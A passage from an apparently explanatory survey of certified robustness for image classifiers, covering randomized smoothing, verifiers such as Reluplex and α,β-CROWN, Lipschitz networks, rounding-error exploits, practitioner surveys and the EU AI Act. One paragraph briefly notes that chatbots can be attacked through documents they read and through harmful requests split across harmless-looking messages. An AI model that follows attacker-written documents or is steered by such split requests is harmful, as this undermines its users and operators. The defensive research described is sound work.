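Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. They required the noise to protect every possible base classifier against ℓ∞ changes of size ε whenever the top class leads by more than γ in probability. The noise distribution must then look nearly the same after any such shift, since otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift. They proved that the average squared noise per value is at least

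(ε²d / 800) · (1 − γ)/γ².

The variance of the noise must therefore grow in proportion to d, and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is close to the best smoothing can do. But the constant is loose. For ε = 4/255 and γ = 0.8 on ImageNet, the formula requires a standard deviation of only 0.12, while Gaussian noise would need about 4.7.

The most general result is that of Yang and colleagues, who let the noise distribution vary with the input in any way. They made two assumptions:

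- If a class has a probability of at least ½ + s at one input, it keeps a probability of at least ½ at every input within the certified radius.
- For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has class probabilities that differ by at least ℓ between them. Without this, the noise could be so strong that all inputs look alike.

If s is small enough compared with ℓ, the certified radius is at most of order 1/√d for ℓ∞ and of order 1 for ℓ2. Gaussian noise reaches both rates.

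The second assumption is stricter for ℓ∞ than it looks. Two pictures that differ in only one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, and no image classifier needs to tell them apart. Larger pictures contain more redundancy, so a classifier can tolerate more noise in them. Cohen and colleagues proved this for a base classifier that first averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves the noise's standard deviation, so doubling a picture's width and height allows twice the noise at the same accuracy and doubles the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ radius stays the same because it is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, which also doubles.

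The ℓ∞ guarantee therefore doesn't have to shrink as resolution rises. The theorems establish how much noise a given ℓ∞ radius requires, and at ImageNet's resolution a radius of 4/255 requires more than current classifiers can tolerate. All three results assume that the certificate uses only class probabilities. Yang and colleagues pointed to a method that gathers more information about the base classifier, but it was about 100 times slower.

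### Removing the noise before classifying

The theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that cleans up the noisy picture before classifying it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did the cleaning with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps and is trained on a wide range of noise levels. They selected the step whose noise level matched σ, ran the model once to estimate the clean picture, and passed the estimate to a standard classifier. They did not retrain either model.

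One pass through the model usually worked better than the full sequence of steps. It returned a blurry picture that was mostly faithful to the original, while the full sequence produced sharper pictures with invented details that could belong to another class.

The method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71.1%, from a previous best of 57%. Part of the improvement may come from the classifier, which was trained on more data than earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. A classifier trained only on that dataset reached 55.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while one pretrained on a larger dataset reached 63.0%. Further training on denoised images raised the first classifier to 63.8%, so the extra data was not essential.

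Even with denoising, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell from 82.8% to 60.0% as the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 1.0. At radius 3.0, the method certified 13.1% of pictures, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced part of the loss to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. If the true noise is σu and the model estimates σû, the classifier receives

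x + σ(u − û)

instead of x, and the error tends to grow with σ. Their remedy is adversarial training applied to the noise rather than the picture. For each training picture, they adjust the noise by a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, then train the classifier on the result.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, using the best noise level for each radius.

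| Method | Runs per picture | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The last row comes from only 100 test pictures, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points. The gain over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 is smaller than this error, but the gain at radius 3.0 is much larger. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 79% at the noise level used for the two smaller radii and 68% at the level used for the two larger ones.

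Even a radius of 3.0 covers an ℓ∞ change of only about 2/255. The best adversarially trained ImageNet network described earlier kept 62% accuracy under attack at 4/255, though without a proof.

Each run also took longer. Carlini and colleagues reported that one pass through the diffusion model and classifier took 1.5 seconds per picture on an A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, 10,000 runs take about four hours.

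### Fewer runs through approximation

Three papers from 2026 changed the sampling procedure, two of them to reduce the computation it needs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaced the noisy runs with a calculation. The method treats all but the network's last layer as linear near the input to calculate how Gaussian noise would spread the class scores. It then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a standard distribution and samples from that, which takes almost no computation. This cut the computation needed for a certificate by nearly a factor of ten, and by up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The method also works without training the network on noisy pictures.

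The certificate is only as reliable as the approximation, although Lin and colleagues argue that the formal guarantee still holds. Cohen's theorem needs a bound on the real network's probabilities, whereas Lin and colleagues' confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution. A linear approximation is most accurate for small noise, but smoothing uses noise hundreds of times longer than the changes it certifies.

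### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some systems count votes only from noisy copies that pass a filter, such as those the network classifies confidently. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, showed that putting these filtered votes into the usual formula can give a false guarantee. Suppose one copy in ten passes the filter and 90% of those vote for class A. The probability that a copy both passes and votes for A is only 0.09. Gaussian noise limits how fast that joint probability can change as the input moves, but the share of passing copies that vote for A can change much faster, because the number of passing copies changes too.

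In their one-dimensional example with σ = 1, a filter keeps only inputs on which the classifier is more than 90% confident. At one point, 57.6% of the surviving votes go to the leading class, and the usual formula gives a safe radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. They also found answers that changed within the supposed safe radius of a confidence filter that other researchers had released.

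The simplest correction is to use the joint probabilities in the formula. If the remaining 10% of survivors in the first example all vote for one other class, the joint probabilities are 0.09 and 0.01. With σ = 0.5, the valid radius is then 0.25 instead of 0.64. The classifier and its answers stay the same, and the correction needs no extra runs.

The usual formula still holds if the set of inputs the filter keeps is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A filter that rejects noisy pictures with pixel values outside a fixed range meets this condition. Clipping those values instead of rejecting the picture also keeps the formula valid, because the clipping is part of the base classifier.

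### Guarantees that hold on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, run the network fewer times in exchange for a weaker guarantee. Their system approves an answer if it passes a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of ordinary inputs so that, on average, the system approves an answer changed by an attacker on at most 5% of future inputs.

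The Gaussian argument makes this hold under attack, but here it applies to the average failure rate instead of to each picture's votes. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.14 can raise a failure rate of 2.7% to at most 5%. In the simplest version, keeping the rate below 2.7% on noisy, unattacked pictures is therefore enough to keep it below 5% under attack.

On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs per picture certified 70% of answers, whether right or wrong. The quicker test certified 56% with 51 runs per picture, 50 to choose the answer by majority vote and one to certify it. Using ordinary smoothing on the pictures that the quicker test rejected raised the total certified to 72%, with an average of 829 runs.

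The 5% limit is an average and does not apply to any particular picture, class or group of users. It also requires that the sample used to set the threshold resemble the inputs the system later receives. An attacker who can choose which pictures to submit could submit mostly those where the test fails, and the limit would then offer little protection.

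## Guarantees computed from a network's weights

A program that reads a network's weights can compute guarantees without the sampling that randomized smoothing requires. It can search for a proof that a trained network has a given property. If the designers built the network to have a known Lipschitz constant, the program can instead divide the margin by a multiple of that constant to get a radius within which the prediction cannot change.

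### Exact search

A ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero. Once a program fixes the side that every unit is on, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find an input that violates a property or show that there is none. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of sides. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoided trying most of them:

1. Give each unit two variables, its input z and its output y, and write the linear parts of the network as equations. Add the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the property to be proved.
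2. Use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, to find values that satisfy the equations. At first, ignore whether each y equals max(0, z).
3. Repair the mismatched pairs one at a time by changing y or z.
4. If one pair needs repair too often, split the problem into a case with z ≥ 0 and y = z and a case with z ≤ 0 and y = 0.

Values that meet every condition are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

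Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and scores five possible instructions. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead in certain positions. It also found an input for which one network gave a different result from the lookup table it was meant to replace.

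Splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others, but the search could still be slow. Checking one property took 4.6 days of computing for 41 networks, and the program timed out on the other four. Proving that one input was robust took 6 seconds at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

The problem is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof encodes one of those problems, 3-SAT, as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit checks a clause:

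y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This is 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 otherwise. The sum over n clauses reaches n only if some input satisfies them all, so deciding whether the network can output n solves the formula. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but another pair of units excludes these by computing max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), which equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1. (The version of this last step in *Reluplex* lets intermediate values through, but the result stands.)

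### Bounds in place of search

Many proofs don't need an exact search, because a rough limit on the output is enough. Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the margin of the correct class is 2.5 − f(x), so the answer is safe if f stays below 2.5. Interval arithmetic carries the range of each quantity through the network:

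1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 2.
3. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 4.

The first two steps are exact, but the third makes the bound loose. The first unit reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, but the intervals don't reflect that both units depend on the same input. The true maximum is 2, so the answer is safe, but the interval bound cannot prove it.

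Linear bounds keep track of the inputs. If a unit's input z ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, its output lies on or below the line

u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here the line is (z + 2)/2 for both units. Adding the two lines gives

f(x) ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel and the bound improves from 4 to 3, but this is still too high. Splitting into cases by whether a unit is on or off lowers it enough. If the first unit is off, the second unit's line already gives f ≤ 2. If the first is on, splitting on the second leaves f = 2x₁ or f = x₁ + x₂, and neither exceeds 2. Combining quickly computed bounds with selective splitting is called branch and bound.

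Smaller budgets make the problem much easier. If both inputs stay within 0.2 of the point (0.5, 0), both units are always on, so the linear bound of 1.4 is exact. The interval bound is 1.8.

### The convex relaxation barrier

A method that describes each unit only by a convex region of its total input z and output y cannot improve the bound of 3. The tightest such region is a triangle, bounded by the line above and by y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. At x = (1, 0), both units output 1, but the triangle allows each to output 1.5.

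Fast verifiers only approximate the best bound that these triangles allow. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute that bound exactly for MNIST and CIFAR networks. The exact bound did little to close the gap between the robustness that verifiers could prove and the robustness measured with PGD.

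A method can overcome the barrier by splitting, by treating several units together or by using more information about each unit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses the third approach, considering a unit's separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so the first unit outputs at most 1 + x₂ and the second at most 1 − x₂. These bounds add up to 2, the exact answer, without splitting.

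### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, most of which ran on a cloud machine with one graphics card. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN settled by a proof or a counterexample.

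| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | About 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

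The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it looks, because some of those problems allow changes to only one pixel. The transformers are tiny, and their inputs could change by at most 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. None of the shares is a certified accuracy, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer and both ResNet benchmarks, had removed images that simple bounds could verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the α,β-CROWN team had also removed the images on which PGD found an adversarial example, so the transformer benchmark would rarely expose a false proof.

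Verification is hard in the worst case, but some problems can still be solved. Four tools settled all 100 formulas in a benchmark of encoded 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. However, verifiers can contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, did so 94 times. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

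### Training a network to be verifiable

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed with interval or linear bounds, instead of the loss on inputs found by an attack, as in adversarial training. Training with interval bounds, the loosest option, often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds estimate the worst-case loss more accurately.

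In 2021, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues linked this paradox to how the bounds change with the weights. Interval bounds change continuously, but some linear methods switch abruptly between two lower lines for a unit, using y ≥ 0 if its input range extends further below zero than above and y ≥ z otherwise. If the range moves from [−1.01, 1] to [−1, 1.01], the lower bound on y at z = −1 jumps from 0 to −1. Tighter bounds can also depend on the weights in more complicated ways, which makes them harder to minimize by gradient descent.

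Loose interval bounds are also less of a problem after training, because gradient descent can tighten them by shrinking the weights and keeping more units on one side of zero. A more precise verifier can then do the final check. But training for tight bounds also removes patterns that help the network classify ordinary images. MTL-IBP, a recent method, limits this effect by minimizing a mixture of the loss under attack and the interval bound on the loss.

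Ladner and colleagues list results for convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, which α,β-CROWN checked with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
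| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier's results don't establish which is more robust, because it timed out on some images. If every timeout were a robust, correctly classified image, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

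At 8/255, the certified accuracy is less than half of the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues' best network achieved under AutoAttack, though that network had far more training data. Little of the gap comes from verification timeouts, so faster verification alone would not close it.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Designers can keep the product of a network's layer constants small by making each layer's matrix W orthogonal, meaning WᵀW is the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance, so its constant is 1, and the product over any number of layers is also 1.

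Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is the difficulty, because an ordinary gradient step breaks the constraint. Earlier networks trained unconstrained matrices and converted them into orthogonal or nearly orthogonal ones at every step, which was slow. *LipNeXt* instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation,

W ← W · exp(A),

where A is a matrix with Aᵀ = −A, which makes exp(A) orthogonal. Training steps are small, so the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are usually accurate enough. In two dimensions, stopping at A² stretches a vector by at most one part in five million at the step sizes where LipNeXt does so. These errors accumulate over many steps, so after each pass through the data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

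The constraint limits what the layers can do. *LipNeXt* proves that a convolution on a single channel, with pixels wrapping around at the edges, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. This rules out standard filters that blur an image or detect edges. Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes them with the orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. LipNeXt also omits the attention layers of ordinary transformers because they have no simple Lipschitz bound.

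ReLU units also work poorly under this constraint. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a ReLU network has to compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each of the network's two layers has a constant of √2, so their product is 2 and the certified radius is half what the true constant would give. LipNeXt avoids this loss by taking the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaving the rest unchanged.

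The table compares Lipschitz networks on ImageNet by their certified accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255 ≈ 0.14. BRONet is an earlier network from 2025.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
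| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The largest LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as the BRONet trained with generated images, but it certifies only half a percentage point more images. Its advantage in accuracy on unaltered images is larger. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. But its accuracy on unaltered images was only 41.0%, 16 points lower than that of the LipNeXt trained for the smaller radius. The two LipNeXt networks have the same architecture, so the drop comes from training for wider margins, not from the orthogonality constraint.

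On 400 of the ImageNet classes, increasing the number of parameters from 64 million to a billion still raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The gain came from widening the network; doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers made almost no difference.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs of either kind treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round at every step, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that proofs about the exact model therefore verify the wrong thing, since the same weights can behave differently on different systems.

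In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found adversarial examples for inputs that an exact verifier had certified as robust. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that rounding in Reluplex could make its results wrong.

A Lipschitz certificate usually underestimates robustness, but the resulting slack is not always enough to absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026) showed this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a formally verified certifier that computed in exact arithmetic. On normally trained 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. A search at the usual radii found none for the test images.

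Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added one million to every unit in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the detail in the scores. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images as robust at radius 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of the certified images. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

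A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The network that actually runs therefore has no Lipschitz constant. Murray's method calculates the largest possible rounding error within the radius and requires the margin to exceed that too. On MNIST, this lowered certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% when the method used high-precision measurements made before deployment. With 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with even fewer significant digits than the one Murray tested, and its certificates don't account for rounding.

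Murray lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. In earlier competitions, the organizers accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions exactly when run on a fixed reference system.

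### Proof search and Lipschitz design compared

The CIFAR-10 figures below come from the standard network trained with MTL-IBP for a budget of 2/255 and from a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained without generated images.

| | Verifying a trained network | Known Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Work per image | Up to 1,000 seconds, sometimes without an answer | One run of the network |
| Accuracy, unaltered | 83.54% | 85.0% |
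| Certified accuracy | 66.04% (ℓ∞, 2/255) | 73.2% (ℓ2, 36/255) |
| Largest network described here | 138 million parameters | 2 billion parameters |

The certified accuracies don't show which method is better, because each budget allows changes that the other forbids.

Neither kind of certificate has the sampling error of randomized smoothing, but both depend on correct software and control of rounding error. The Lipschitz check is easier to trust because its code is short enough to verify formally. Smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% with 10,000 runs per picture, while LipNeXt certified 22.4% with one run per picture.

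Verification can also prove properties other than robustness to small perturbations. The ACAS Xu result about an aircraft directly ahead covers a range of distances, angles and speeds. A Lipschitz certificate covers only a ball around one input, so proving the same result with such certificates would require covering the entire region with overlapping balls.

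## What practitioners need and what certificates cover

Every certificate described so far concerns one model, one input, one norm and one budget. People who deploy a model worry more broadly about whether an attacker can make the whole system do harm. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that this gap is large enough for certificates to create a false sense of security, though some of their arguments are stronger than others.

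### Certificates for attacked inputs

Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that an adversarial example can have a certificate too. The certificate applies to the input the model received, which someone may already have tampered with. Certified accuracy leaves out wrong answers, but a deployed system has no correct labels to check against. To illustrate this, they describe a classifier that gives the same class with a probability of 0.75 whatever the input. Every input gets a certificate, but with ten equally common classes the classifier is wrong 90% of the time.

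A certificate computed on the input a system receives still limits what an attacker can have achieved. Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the system receives an input x' with a certified radius greater than ε. The original input lies within ε of x', so the model would have given it the same answer, and the attack cannot have caused any error. An operator can therefore accept only answers whose radius exceeds ε and send the rest to a person. An attacker limited to ε can cause extra work but cannot change an accepted answer, apart from the small chance of a sampling error if the system uses randomized smoothing.

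Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant under these conditions, but the conditions require the operator to know the attacker's norm and budget. If ε is 0.5 and the attacker moves the input by 2, the model may well give a wrong answer with a certified radius of 0.6. They conclude that a missing certificate is the only reliable information a user gets. This conclusion is too strong when something outside the model limits the attacker, but such limits are rare.

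Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees the certified radius knows that no change within it will succeed and can start searching farther out. They therefore advise showing radii only to trusted users. Following this advice has little downside, but the danger is limited. Publishing a radius makes attacks outside it easier to find but doesn't create new ones, and an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the radius anyway.

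### Changing the norm

An attacker does not have to use the norm that the certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues prove that if a certificate has radius r in the ℓp norm and inputs have d values, it guarantees an ℓq radius of only

r · min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)).

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255 ≈ 0.03, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 radius, because the attacker can put the whole change into one value.

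Switching norms shrinks a certificate to a radius that the operator can calculate in advance. Cullen and colleagues put this less exactly when they write that switching norms can negate any certificate. The operator can also choose a certificate for the norm that matters most, or combine several, which takes more computation.

A radius also means little without some knowledge of the data. A certificate with a radius of 2 might cover every other sample or none. Cullen and colleagues add that results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not hold for a company's own data, and that papers rarely report time and memory in a way that lets users compare methods. The verification competition described in the previous section compares tools on shared terms, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks. Researchers can answer these complaints with better measurements, such as the distances between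 classes that Yang and colleagues published.

### False confidence

The last argument is that managers who hear that a model has a "guarantee" may neglect other protection. Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and answer that complacency could cancel the benefit. They also consider the reply that researchers write for technical readers who understand the limits, and answer that as these systems spread, less technical people will rely on them.

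Their evidence is indirect and comes partly from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without exposing individuals, where critics warned that formal guarantees could turn into advertising. Interviews in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) lend the worry some support. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against adversarial attacks. They assumed this even though the libraries had no certificate, so a product that did have one could easily inspire too much trust.

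As a remedy, Cullen and colleagues suggest a project for certificates similar to OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project that checks both its proofs and its code before releasing them. This would be useful even to experts, given the rounding errors that Murray found.

### Attacks outside the norm ball

A sticker on a road sign changes a small area by a large amount, and people can usually still read the sign. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a sticker of 50 × 50 covers about 5% of the area. If it changes each of the 7,500 colour values it covers by 0.5, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 43. The best smoothing methods certify fewer than a third of ImageNet pictures even at a radius of 3.

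Moving the camera slightly can have a similar effect. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half white, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns one column from black to white or back. That changes 672 values and has an ℓ2 length of about 26, but nobody would notice it. Cullen and colleagues name shifts and rotations as attacks that the usual norms are unlikely to cover.

Certificates can cover such changes if they describe them differently. A rotation has one parameter, its angle, so a proof can cover a range of angles instead of a ball of pixel values. For patches, one method is to classify pieces of the picture separately and take a vote. If the picture is divided into 49 blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, a square patch no larger than a block can touch at most four of them. If the leading class has 30 votes and the runner-up has 12, the worst patch moves four votes to the runner-up,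 making the count 26 to 16, and the prediction stays the same. The drawback is that a small block may not show enough of an object to recognize it.

Robustness is harder to prove for physical objects because the pixels depend on distance, angle, lighting and the camera. A proof would need a mathematical description of all of these and would hold only as far as that description was accurate.

A guarantee for single inputs also weakens when an attacker can try several. If 70% of a system's inputs have a certificate and an attacker can choose among ten unrelated photographs, the chance that at least one lacks a certificate is 97%. That photograph may still be safe, but without a guarantee. With smoothing, each certificate has a probability of up to 0.1% of being false, so a million certified inputs could include a thousand false certificates.

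A deployed model is usually one part of a larger system. A certificate for the image that reaches the model does not automatically cover the file a user uploads, because other software may crop or resize it first. A certificate for a user's message to a chatbot does not cover the documents the chatbot reads, which an attacker may have written. An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless.

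### The attacks that practitioners report

Industry seems to worry more about other attacks than about small pixel changes. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organizations, ten of them in cybersecurity, and asked which attack would affect them most. Of the 28, 10 chose poisoning, which corrupts the training data, 6 chose theft of the model, and 2 chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, perhaps because none of the organizations made things like cars or drones. Of the 25 that said whether they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 said they did not.

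Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found few confirmed attacks. Twenty-four practitioners said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of the five were poisoning, including one where workers who feared automation sabotaged the labels they were paid to produce. The other three were evasion, the security term for attacks that use adversarial inputs. One involved job applicants gaming a recruitment system. The other two involved image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the practitioners doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Practitioners who thought evasion irrelevant most often said that attackers could not reach the model's inputs.

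A year later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about that access directly in a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack, while 34.6% gave them enough for a black-box one. The table compares how many queries outsiders may make with how many the published black-box attacks needed.

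| Queries allowed | Practitioners | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.5% | – |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Few companies set their query limit at the number of queries most published attacks needed, though these attacks would also work on systems with higher limits or none. Another 7.4% of practitioners let outsiders submit inputs but showed them no outputs. An attacker has to rely on transfer against those systems, and Grosse and colleagues call for more research on that case.

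These figures measure access, not how many systems an attacker could fool. They still affect how useful a certificate is, since it holds even against an attacker who knows every weight. A company whose attackers can make only 50 queries would lose accuracy or use more computing time to protect against a stronger attacker than it faces.

Attacks on language models seem to be more common. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders, and 32% said their organization had faced an attack that used an AI application's prompt in the past year. This figure may include failed attempts. It also does not measure growth since the earlier surveys, because Gartner asked different people a different question.

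Siva Kumar and colleagues also recorded that one engineer wanted to know a model's confidence levels, expected performance and likely failures under attack. The engineer asked, "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" Certified accuracy covers performance under attacks within a stated budget, but the worst outcome depends on what the rest of the system does with a wrong answer.

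### Legal and official requirements

Article 15 of the EU AI Act names adversarial examples. It covers high-risk systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act turns some ethical principles into legal duties for these systems.

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks.

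The Article sets no perturbation norm or budget, and no minimum accuracy under attack. Instead, it calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A certificate could help show that a provider has prevented some attacks, but detecting and responding to attacks requires other measures.

As of December 2026, these duties are law but do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, changed the timetable after delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the existing product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

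The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It gives attacks and defences common names and codes, which helps organizations describe threats in the same terms. For example, jailbreaks that seek harmful content come under misuse violations, with the code NISTAML.018. The taxonomy creates no legal duties and sets no pass mark. Under NIST's separate framework for managing AI risk, security is continuous work, so a certificate would be one measurement among many.

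### Estimating the risk from transferred attacks

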